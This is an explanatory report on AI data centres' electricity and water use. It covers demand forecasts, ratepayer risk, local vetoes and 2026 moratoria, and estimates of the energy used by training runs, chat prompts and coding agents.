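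In *The World's Data Plan*, UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the 2020 study, Masanet said there was enough room for efficiency gains for several more years, but warned of a possible sharp rise in electricity use later in the decade. American data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Extending the earlier flat trend would have underestimated this growth, though the error would have been smaller than Huber and Mills's overestimate. Koomey and colleagues think the present surge may resemble the years from 2000 to 2005, when data-centre electricity use roughly doubled before companies focused on efficiency. Companies could do so again, but Koomey and Masanet say it isn't yet clear how much of AI's growth efficiency will offset.

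There are good reasons to distrust the largest current forecasts. Developers often approach several utilities about one project, so the same data centre can be counted in several forecasts. London Economics International (2025) also finds that the industry's business model leads to overestimates. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, calculated that American utilities may be overstating data-centre demand by as much as 40%, according to Canary Media. But Wilson, who worked on that analysis, told Utility Dive that the country still faced around 140 gigawatts of growth in five years despite the overestimate.

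### Prices, planning and who pays for a bad forecast

A data centre needs a grid connection, a water supply and permission to build, and it pays for what it uses. In many American states, utilities must set out how they will meet future demand and compare the options on cost, reliability and sometimes emissions. Eberle and Kadoch (2026), in *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads*, urge regulators to apply this process to data centres by requiring utilities to explain their forecasts and test several scenarios. On this view, the means of oversight already exist, and officials need to use them properly.

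More demand for electricity doesn't have to mean higher bills. Power plants and grids are expensive to build even if they aren't fully used, so a steady new customer can spread the expense over more kilowatt-hours. The IEA expects this where a system has spare capacity. Where supply is tight, the utility may have to build more, and prices can rise. Data centres have not raised rates in California so far, according to a California State Assembly paper citing the state's utility regulator, though the paper contrasts this with other states, including Illinois, that had double-digit increases. Masley makes a similar argument that a data centre mainly raises water prices for other businesses, because most American water utilities charge homes and businesses separately.

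This defence is weaker if Koomey is right about inflated forecasts, because utilities build for the demand they expect. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues point out in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* that if the data centres don't come, other customers often pay for the idle plant, since utilities are guaranteed to recover their costs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes how a public power agency in Washington State that had relied on a faulty demand forecast announced in 1983 that it couldn't pay $2.25 billion, the largest public bond failure in American history.

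Regulators can shift this risk back to the data centre by requiring a deposit or a "take-or-pay" contract, under which the customer pays for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* describes planners and regulators starting to use such tools over the past 18 months. This supports the claim that the costs are manageable, but it also suggests that the older rules weren't enough by themselves.

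Prices also leave out some damage, such as the warming from a gas-fired plant's emissions, unless the government charges for carbon. This applies to every other customer on that grid too, so it supports a carbon price at least as much as rules aimed at AI.

### What AI might save

AI could also reduce resource use elsewhere in the economy, for example by running factories more efficiently or carrying more power on existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of final energy use worldwide, if people overcome the barriers to wider adoption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. The comparison is loose because the saving includes fuels as well as electricity, but if the saving were achieved, AI could save far more energy than it used.

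The estimate describes potential savings, though, and nobody has measured them. It assumes that AI applications already working in some places will spread. To measure a saving, researchers would have to record energy use before and after a system was installed, and compare the change with that at similar sites without one. Barriers to adoption are also considerable. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The estimate also covers all kinds of AI, so the savings can't all be attributed to generative AI.

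The 13-exajoule saving also excludes the extra energy demand from economic growth caused by AI. In the same report, the IEA estimates that this growth could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI. A 4% rise would more than cancel a 3% saving, and the wide adoption needed for the saving would also push the rise towards 4%.

Koomey and Masanet list effects of AI that could help or harm the environment. AI may help grids absorb more renewable power, but it may also make oil and gas cheaper to extract, draw passengers from public transport into self-driving cars, and sell people more things through better advertising. They conclude that nobody can know in advance whether AI will increase or decrease energy use in the long run. This conclusion is more believable because Microsoft and the utility company Veolia, which published the article, might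 be expected to promise a saving. Koomey and Masanet want researchers to agree on standard test cases and measure energy use and economic results before and after each new AI system is introduced. They add that economists may need new models to study the wider effects, because the current ones don't represent technological change in enough detail.

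## The argument for local vetoes and pauses on construction

Community groups, some environmental organisations and a growing number of legislators argue that a data centre's share of national electricity or water use matters little to a town whose wells are running low or whose bills are rising. They want local vetoes, moratoriums or, in many cases, both. A local veto would let residents or their council refuse a particular project. A moratorium pauses approvals or construction, usually while a government writes rules.

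*Water & Data Centers*, a 2026 white paper for water campaigners and the foundations that fund them, puts the case fairly mildly. It recommends that national organisations give communities technical help so that residents can assess a proposal and then block it or negotiate enforceable benefits. It also warns against treating its recommendations as a checklist for a "good data center", because officials should first ask whether it should be built at all.

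### Why neighbours want the power to refuse

A data centre burdens the people who live near it, while most of the gains go elsewhere, because its users and shareholders may live anywhere. Municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, according to the white paper, and households can have to pay when those systems need expensive upgrades. Developers are also more likely to build near communities of color, according to the paper. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years before it reached the ballot.

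This argument doesn't depend on Masley being wrong about the national figures.

Campaigners also object to secrecy. Developers often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may learn the terms of a deal only after the council has agreed to it. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia called for a statewide moratorium in August 2026 after visiting a proposed OpenAI site, and complained that developers were "not operating in partnership with communities", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). *Data Drain* (2025), an article from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, describes communities that court data centres with tax breaks and then can't meet their demands for land, water and power.

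The effects of building a data centre are also hard to reverse. By the time it opens, the utility may have built power lines and generators that customers will be paying off for years. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found state bills that would require developers to set aside money to restore abandoned sites, but that money would not replace the groundwater a site had used. A one-year pause delays the benefits by a year, but a badly placed data centre does harm for as long as it runs. That is a good reason to wait if officials use the year to measure the aquifer or write a rule, but otherwise they will face the same decision a year later.

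### Evaluation or a halt

Bashir and colleagues share the worry about uncounted costs, but they called an outright halt to AI impractical and want analysts to weigh its uses against those costs. This requires judging what AI is used for, while a veto applies to a building. A planning board can't know whether a proposed data centre will serve medical research or advertising, since the operator can move the same servers from one to the other. A veto doesn't require that knowledge, because residents only have to decide whether they accept the local harm. That makes it much easier to apply than a benefit–cost evaluation, but it may also ignore most of the benefits.

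A government can combine the two approaches by stopping construction in order to study it, as New York and Texas did in 2026. Bashir argued in 2025 that slower construction would let companies match more of it with renewable power. A pause might achieve some of that, but only if people keep building wind and solar plants in the meantime.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

*Water & Data Centers* reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 American projects, worth more than $41 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. More than 100 new campaigns began in the same three months.

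Other trackers give quite different figures, partly because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that opposition stopped, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a dollar estimate for the same quarter.

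| Source and what it counts | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Water & Data Centers*: cancelled | January–March | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| TechSpot: blocked or delayed | January–March | 75 | about $130 billion |
| TechSpot: blocked or delayed | April–June | 45 | $68 billion |
| Johnson: stopped by opposition | July–September | 16 | – |
| McLaren: halted | July–September | – | $64 billion |
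| Heatmap News: cancelled | July–September | – | about $130 billion |
| Heatmap News: cancelled | January to early October | – | at least $260 billion |

The first-quarter figure of 20 projects looks plausible, because Heatmap's totals imply roughly $130 billion of cancellations in the first half of the year, well above the $41.7 billion reported for the first three months. But the third-quarter estimates differ by a factor of two, and Heatmap thinks even its own is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae's count rose from seven projects in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later.

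None of these totals measures how much computing capacity companies failed to build. Developers can revive a cancelled project elsewhere, and some cancelled proposals may have been duplicates or lacked money or a grid connection. Heatmap found that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026, but judging how much the backlash mattered would also require the cancellation rate for unopposed projects.

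### Local votes and pauses

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an elections encyclopedia. They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoria and seven other measures, and rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement. Three more local votes, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due in December.

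These lopsided results aren't a representative sample of American opinion. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people already oppose a project, and of the 41, nine were non-binding and 21 were in Ohio, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. A poll is better evidence of opinion across a whole state, and Trapnell cites one from October in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

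Most local limits never go to a public vote. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, cites a tracker that had counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The count includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoria, so it is a better measure of how fast local governments have started to act than of how many have stopped construction. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that adopted restrictions before any developer had applied, to give themselves time to write rules.

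### Statewide and national proposals

*Water & Data Centers* found moratorium bills in at least 11 states in early 2026. By July, 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

Maine nearly became the first state to pause the construction of large data centres. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council.

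New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on 4 June as part of a wider package of rules, according to *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed an executive order that pauses projects above 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. Her reasons included the depletion of natural resources, according to *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). The order is less restrictive than the legislature's bill. On 2 December, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill had not yet reached her desk and that lawmakers wanted the order to go further.

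Texas followed in August, when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, barred new data centres from joining the state's grid until regulators had reviewed their energy and water use (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The August order could delay about 300 large data centres but left out many other projects (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

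Most new state laws are milder. Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, counted 47 bills and resolutions that states had adopted in 2026 sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives and 12 called for data or a study. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation in early December while campaigners pushed for a moratorium. Californian organisers are aiming for a statewide moratorium in 2027.

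In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced legislation for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Some House Democrats campaigned for it again on 17 November, two weeks after their party won control of both chambers, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium that month. Neither chamber had passed the legislation by early December.

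The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has a different purpose from most local pauses. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws, broad labour protections and measures to protect local communities. The ban would stay in place even if a town solved every problem with its water supply. Bernard notes that objections to AI itself motivate some local activists but hardly appear in state bills.

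### What a model ordinance would require

In *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects*, Horwitt and Raffensperger (2026) offer a sample ordinance that local governments can adapt. They wrote it for places like Newton County, Georgia, where residents blame data centres for damaged wells and rising water bills. Several state constitutions recognise a right to a clean environment, and Horwitt and Raffensperger infer from this that government holds water in trust for the public and must protect its quality and quantity.

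The main tool is the precautionary principle, under which a government acts to prevent harm even when the science is uncertain. Officials set goals for the water supply, respond to early warnings and look for less harmful alternatives. The developer has to show that the project is safe, and the public has to give free, prior and informed consent.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. Suppose a developer wants two million litres a day from an aquifer that nobody has measured properly. If residents have to prove that their wells will drop, they will probably lose for lack of data. If the developer has to prove that the wells won't drop, the project can't proceed without better data, so the developer has a reason to pay for the measurements. The government then has to decide how much proof is enough, because nobody can show that a large building carries no risk. Informed consent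 is also hard to reconcile with non-disclosure agreements, since residents can't consent to terms they haven't seen.

An ordinance also has to define whom it covers and what counts as water use. A typical large data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, so one that withdraws 600,000 gallons a day consumes about 444,000. It would exceed a daily limit of 500,000 gallons if the limit applied to withdrawal, but not if it applied to consumption.

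In November, Grove City, Ohio, adopted a similar rule requiring voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) of water a day. These developments must also meet enforceable standards for their effects on the community. Data centres will usually reach the electricity limit before the water limit. At the modelled US average of 0.36 litres per kWh, computing equipment would have to draw about 220 megawatts before cooling it consumed 500,000 gallons a day. Even at 1.8 litres per kWh, the estimate for AI data centres, it would have to draw about 44 megawatts.

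Other towns have chosen narrower rules. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, also in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

### Objections and replies

If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it somewhere with weaker rules. Moving the project from a dry river basin to a wet one may reduce the strain on water supplies, but a refusal helps the climate only if the new site has cleaner power or the developer abandons the project. The new site may also be in a poorer town with less capacity to organise, which would conflict with the movement's concern about who lives next to data centres.

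Wider pauses would leave developers fewer places to build, and the industry seems to take that possibility seriously. Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, report fears among AI's advocates that New York's order would embolden Democrats in other states. But even a national moratorium could push construction abroad.

Refusing data centres also costs money, because they can bring investment and property tax. New York's order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Campaigners reply that governments give tax incentives to projects that create few permanent jobs. That's a fair criticism of the incentives, but a state can abolish them without stopping construction, as Maine did.

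Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, agrees that ordinary customers shouldn't pay for AI companies' infrastructure but calls a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly". He would make developers pay the extra costs they cause. This would address higher bills but do little for people kept awake by the noise.

A pause could also delay useful services. Supporters can reply that the Maine towns' moratoria last six months and New York's lasts at most a year, and that the largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. They can't make the same argument for the national bill, which has no end date. Warnock's proposal for Georgia would lift the moratorium for projects that don't raise bills, cause air, water or noise pollution, or involve secret deals. The pollution condition would rule out almost any large building if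 read strictly.

The objection I find hardest to answer applies to vetoes of every kind.

If a project's harms are local and its benefits are spread over millions of people, neighbours have a reason to refuse it even when it does far more good than harm. They could block wind farms and power lines for the same reason. Horwitt and Raffensperger's ordinance already covers carbon capture plants, which are meant to slow climate change, although both of them doubt that the technology works.

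Supporters of a veto can answer that it gives residents something to bargain with. If a data centre is worth as much as its developer believes, the developer can afford to offer the town quieter equipment, a new water main or a share of the revenue. Such a deal works best when the town can enforce it and when the people who vote on it are the ones who bear the harm. An aquifer often runs under several towns, and if one of them accepts a data centre, a local veto gives the others no say.

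## How much electricity a training run and a single use take

Masley's comparison of a typical prompt with a few seconds of microwave cooking leaves out training, and it doesn't show how much electricity is used by software agents that may work on a job for half an hour. Hardly anyone outside the companies can measure this electricity use directly, so most published figures are calculations whose accuracy depends on their inputs.

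### Estimating a training run

*Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, gives the usual formula for training:

electricity in kWh = number of chips × hours × average power per chip in kW × PUE

Analysts often multiply the number of chips by the hours they run to get "GPU-hours". A thousand GPUs running for 100 hours make 100,000 GPU-hours. The chips' average power is harder to find, so many estimates use the rated maximum instead. This gives an upper limit on the chips' electricity use, since they typically draw 60 to 80% of their rating. The formula also leaves out the processors, memory and network switches around the GPUs, so more careful estimates include a factor for them.

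Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used this fuller version to estimate the electricity that went into Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Its inputs were:

- 246 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips
- a rated maximum of 0.7 kW per chip
- an average draw of three-quarters of that maximum
- a factor of 2.03 for the other hardware
- a PUE of 1.2

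246 million × 0.7 × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 315 million kWh

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.31 TWh, of electricity. The least certain input is the number of GPU-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. The estimate also depends on the factor used to account for other hardware. Morrison and colleagues use 1.74 for their own H100 cluster, which would lower the Grok 4 estimate to about 270 GWh.

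How large 310 GWh seems depends on the comparison. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, equates it to all the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, including fuel for cars and heating. Ostrovsky also puts an American household's electricity use at about 29 kWh a day, so 310 GWh would supply some 29,000 homes for a year.

Estimates for older models are far lower. Rottenberg and colleagues list about 1.3 GWh for GPT-3 (2020), 1.1 GWh for Gopher (2021), and 0.3 GWh for OPT and 0.4 GWh for BLOOM (both 2022). They also cite an estimate of 7.2 GWh for GPT-4 (2023). If these are roughly right, Grok 4 took more than 40 times as much electricity as GPT-4 and about 240 times as much as GPT-3. People still quote the GPT-3 figure as the electricity needed to train "an AI model", but it is a poor guide to the largest models now.

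The power a training run draws at any one moment has grown more slowly. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg estimates in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest run as of August 2026 drew just over 100 megawatts, about 20 times as much as GPT-3's training run. A run at that power would need about four months to use 310 GWh.

Grok 4 is more than a year old. Bahi and colleagues note that leading developers have not disclosed the computing, energy or emissions behind several of their recent models, so anyone estimating these figures must again guess the GPU-hours.

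### Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

Even an exact figure for the final training run would leave out most of the electricity used to develop a model. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues put the final runs at 1.95 GWh and the whole project at 12.3 GWh. Experiments and failed runs account for about 8.3 GWh of the difference, and generating artificial training data for about 2 GWh.

In an earlier study of a simpler process, the same group had found that development took only about half of the computing. The share has risen because developers have added stages, and each needs its own experiments. Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, is so large that the final runs still made up almost a third of its computing time. In the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions or reason, the final runs made up less than a tenth.

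Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The later training of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took 98 megawatt-hours of electricity. That was 17 times as much as the later training of its ordinary counterpart took, but only 5% of the electricity used in all the final runs.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an openly developed Swiss model, logs training runs that took roughly 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh. These runs made up 22% of the project's total allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh. The share was similar for Olmo 3, whose final runs made up 18% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation. The Apertus energy figures are based on an assumed draw of 560 watts per chip module and exclude the building's overhead, so they are somewhat low.

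These estimates are sensitive to ordinary assumptions even when the developer is open about its work. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) estimates that the research behind a speech model called Moshi used 5.23 GWh in the central case. The total ranges from 3.35 to 6.04 GWh as assumed GPU use varies from 50 to 100% and PUE from 1.10 to 1.40.

Commercial developers don't publish records like these, but some have disclosed what they spend. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

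Spending is only a rough guide to electricity use, because experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, and an idle GPU costs the same to rent but draws less power. If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, and its electricity use was proportional to its spending, its research and development while Grok 4 was being built would have used roughly 1.4 to 3.2 TWh. Both assumptions are guesses, and the total would include work on other models.

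Counting only final training runs can make computing use appear to fall when it has risen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. If a rule had required developers to report only final runs, OpenAI's figures would have shown a decrease.

### How Google measured a prompt

For a company that owns the machines, the electricity used for inference is easier to measure than to estimate. Elsworth and colleagues took readings from the power supplies of the computers behind Google's Gemini app, including those running small supporting models that route prompts or rank answers. They added the electricity used by idle machines and building overhead, then divided the total for a day or longer by the number of prompts in that period.

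Elsworth and colleagues calculated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, of which accelerators used 0.14 Wh. They also included a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which covers only accelerators in the most efficient data centres, because measuring this way is similar to how researchers usually test models in a laboratory.

Results from laboratory tests vary widely. For the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, one method gave roughly 0.3 Wh per prompt and another gave roughly 1.7 Wh, about six times as much. Batching, which means handling many people's requests together, can explain much of a gap like this, because the server can read the model from memory once for the whole batch instead of once for each request. Commercial services batch heavily, and some laboratory tests don't batch at all.

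Google's figure is the best public measurement of a chatbot in normal use, but "median" has an unusual meaning here. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted prompts in that order and reported the average for the model that served the halfway prompt.

Suppose that, of every 100 prompts, a small model answers 30 at 0.1 Wh each, a medium one answers 60 at 0.24 Wh each and a large one answers 10 at 5 Wh each. The median by this method is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.67 Wh. If the energy used by each of the large model's prompts doubled to 10 Wh, the mean would rise to 1.17 Wh and the median would stay at 0.24 Wh.

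That stability makes the median a good answer to "what does my question use?" and a bad one to "what does Gemini use?"

The figure covers only text prompts in one app, so it also excludes images, video and the coding agents that other companies build on Google's models. It depends on the date too, since the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier.

OpenAI has published much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain how the company calculated this, whether "average" meant the mean or the median, or whether it included idle machines and cooling. The figure is close to Google's, which makes it believable, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

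### Putting 134 estimates on one boundary

In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used in inference from 13 sources and converted them to a common measurement boundary. The boundary includes accelerators, the rest of the server and the building's overhead, but not idle machines, manufacturing or training.

Bahi converts estimates that cover only accelerators by multiplying them by 1.72, because accelerators accounted for 58% of the energy in Google's measurement and 1 ÷ 0.58 is about 1.72. He multiplies estimates that cover the whole server but not the building by a PUE of 1.13. He leaves all other estimates unchanged, including the few with no stated boundary. For each task, he then selects the most relevant estimates and uses their median as a reference value.

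| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

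Google's two figures can be used to test the method. Multiplying the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well below the 0.24 Wh that Google measured. The conversion can account for the energy used by equipment the narrow figure leaves out, but not for the fact that the narrow figure comes from busier, more efficient machines. Bahi's converted laboratory results may therefore still be too low for a real service whose machines are less busy.

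The value for short answers is the most reliable. The 33 estimates for that task range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the highest is an early calculation from 2023 and the lowest is for a very small model. The five estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or a typical large commercial service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Altman gave one of these five figures without explaining it, so the agreement is a little weaker than it looks.

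The other values are less reliable. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning answers come from one modelling study, so any mistake in its assumptions would carry over to them. The estimates for video come from open models at modest resolutions, and the highest is 220 times the lowest.

Reasoning answers in the table take 14 times as much energy as short answers, partly because the two are doing different tasks. They take only twice as much as a longer ordinary answer, for which Bahi gives 2.3 Wh. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, controlled for the task by running the same models on the same tests with reasoning switched on and off. Across 44 pairs, switching it on multiplied GPU energy by about 3.7 on average.

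### Why a typical figure can't be multiplied

A university might estimate how much electricity its staff and students use through AI by multiplying a published figure for a typical prompt by the number of prompts they send. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, built a simulation to find out how wrong this estimate would be. It covers six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem-solving, on four AI model designs based on published ones.

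The median simulated request took 0.297 Wh, close to the figures from Google and OpenAI even though the researchers didn't tune the model to match them. The mean was 0.797 Wh. The top 10% of requests used 57.8% of the energy, and the top 1% used 22.6%.

For an Australian university with 20,000 students, Garland and Heneghan estimate 17.17 million messages a year at 2026 levels of use. Multiplying by the median gives:

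17.17 million × 0.297 Wh ≈ 5.1 megawatt-hours

The full model gives 17.3 megawatt-hours, about 3.4 times as much. Using the mean would give 13.7, so most of the error comes from choosing the wrong kind of average. The rest arises mainly because one visible message can trigger several hidden model calls, which can require more computation.

That second source of error grows in the 2030 scenario, in which agents do much more of the work. People at the university send 64.6 million messages, but the models handle 140 million calls. Multiplying messages by the median understates the total by a factor of about 15. Using the mean instead would still give only 18% of it.

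These results depend on an assumed mix of requests, and nobody has published the real mix at a large provider. In the simulation, 12 to 25% of users' requests involve reasoning and another 2 to 10% involve deep problem-solving. Those shares may be too high for ordinary users, since more than 90% of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, which Ostrovsky says do little of this "thinking". Fewer such requests would narrow the gap between median and mean. The estimated total is also uncertain, ranging from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours for the university in 2026.

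The direction of the error is much safer than its size, since it depends only on a small number of requests being very heavy.

### What an agent uses

A coding agent reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again, calling the model at each step. Each call includes the job's history so far, which grows with every step. Providers avoid some of this computation by caching, which means keeping the results of processing earlier text in memory so the model can reuse them.

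TokWatt's figures for agents come from two analysts, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in their own logs and multiplied the counts by an estimated energy per token. Couch assumes 1,950 Wh per million tokens of output, 390 Wh per million tokens of new input and 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache.

A hypothetical task with 20,000 tokens of output, 100,000 of new input and 2 million read from the cache would use 39 + 39 + 78 Wh, or 156 Wh in total. Half of that comes from the cache, where the evidence is weakest because no provider discloses how much energy a cached token uses. Couch puts it at 10% of the energy used by a new input token, while Hausfather tries values from 1 to 25%. With Hausfather's range, the same task would use between 86 and 273 Wh.

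Counting tokens is also an unreliable way to tell which of two models uses more energy. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generate put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. The value of 150 Wh for an agentic task is a reasonable placeholder, but it rests on a single estimate based on token counts.

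Researchers have begun to measure electricity use directly. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 50 real programming problems, using a server with two current-generation Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The average task used about 830 Wh, over five times Bahi's reference value. That is about 35 minutes of work at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts.

The GPUs used 56% of the electricity, so software that reads only their meters would have missed the other 44%. Their power draw fell from about 800 to 150 watts while the agent ran tests or searched files, but the ordinary processors stayed busy and the fans kept running.

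A commercial agent would probably use the hardware far more efficiently than the one Luo and colleagues tested. They ran one job at a time, with no batching, and the agent used 63 times as much energy per token of output as the same server did when handling many chat requests together. Mathematics problems, also run one at a time but without tools or a growing history, used 32 times as much per token as batched chat. So most of the gap probably comes from the lack of batching, and the agent's way of working roughly doubles the energy used per token.

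If a provider could batch an agent's calls as well as it batches chat, the average task might take only about 26 Wh on this server. That is optimistic, since long histories fill memory and leave less room for other users' requests. The model also had only 27 billion parameters, and a larger one could need much more. Bahi's 150 Wh falls between these extremes, but the test setup was too unlike a commercial service for the measurements to confirm that figure.

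### From one person's day to a billion people's

Someone who uses 24 Wh of electricity a day uses an average of one watt, because a day has 24 hours. A billion such people use a billion watts, or one gigawatt (GW), which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dividing one person's daily watt-hours by 24 therefore gives the gigawatts needed if a billion people used that much.

Ten short answers a day at 0.34 Wh each use 3.4 Wh. If one of the ten is an agentic task instead, the day's total rises to 153 Wh.

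| One person's day | Wh per day | Average power for a billion people | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short answers | 3.4 | 0.14 GW | 1.2 TWh |
| Nine short answers and one agentic task | 153 | 6.4 GW | 56 TWh |
| Ten agentic tasks | 1,500 | 62.5 GW | 548 TWh |

The number of requests is the same in each row, but the last row takes about 440 times as much electricity as the first. The last row's electricity use nearly equals the 565 TWh that the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026, which Bahi uses for comparison. Across the range for agentic tasks, the 62.5 GW could be from 25 to 121 GW.

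This example is not a forecast. Few people have ten programming jobs a day to hand over, and an agent that books a restaurant may need much less electricity than one that repairs software. The energy per task is also likely to fall. But the example shows that AI's electricity use need not stay small just because a chatbot answer uses a trivial amount.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that chat answers were a minor part of its electricity use in late 2024. ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day that December, which at 0.34 Wh each would need an average of about 14 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 600 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 1,900 a year later. The messages would account for just over 2% of the 2024 capacity.

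Altman's figure could still be right, because capacity is the most a company can draw, not its average use, and much of OpenAI's went to research and training. ChatGPT also generates images, and other businesses pay to run OpenAI's models. But the gap is so wide that multiplying 0.34 Wh by the number of ChatGPT messages is a poor way to estimate how much electricity the company needs.

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between development and inference in 2025. If its electricity use followed the same split, counting development would about double the energy attributed to each use. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh per message to a free chatbot includes development and fits this well, but it also comes from Epoch AI, so it isn't independent support.

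### What providers would have to publish

For training, a developer would need to publish its GPU-hours, metered power and power usage effectiveness (PUE), and include experiments, failed runs and data generation. These records, which the developer should already have, would replace the weakest assumptions in the Grok 4 estimate.

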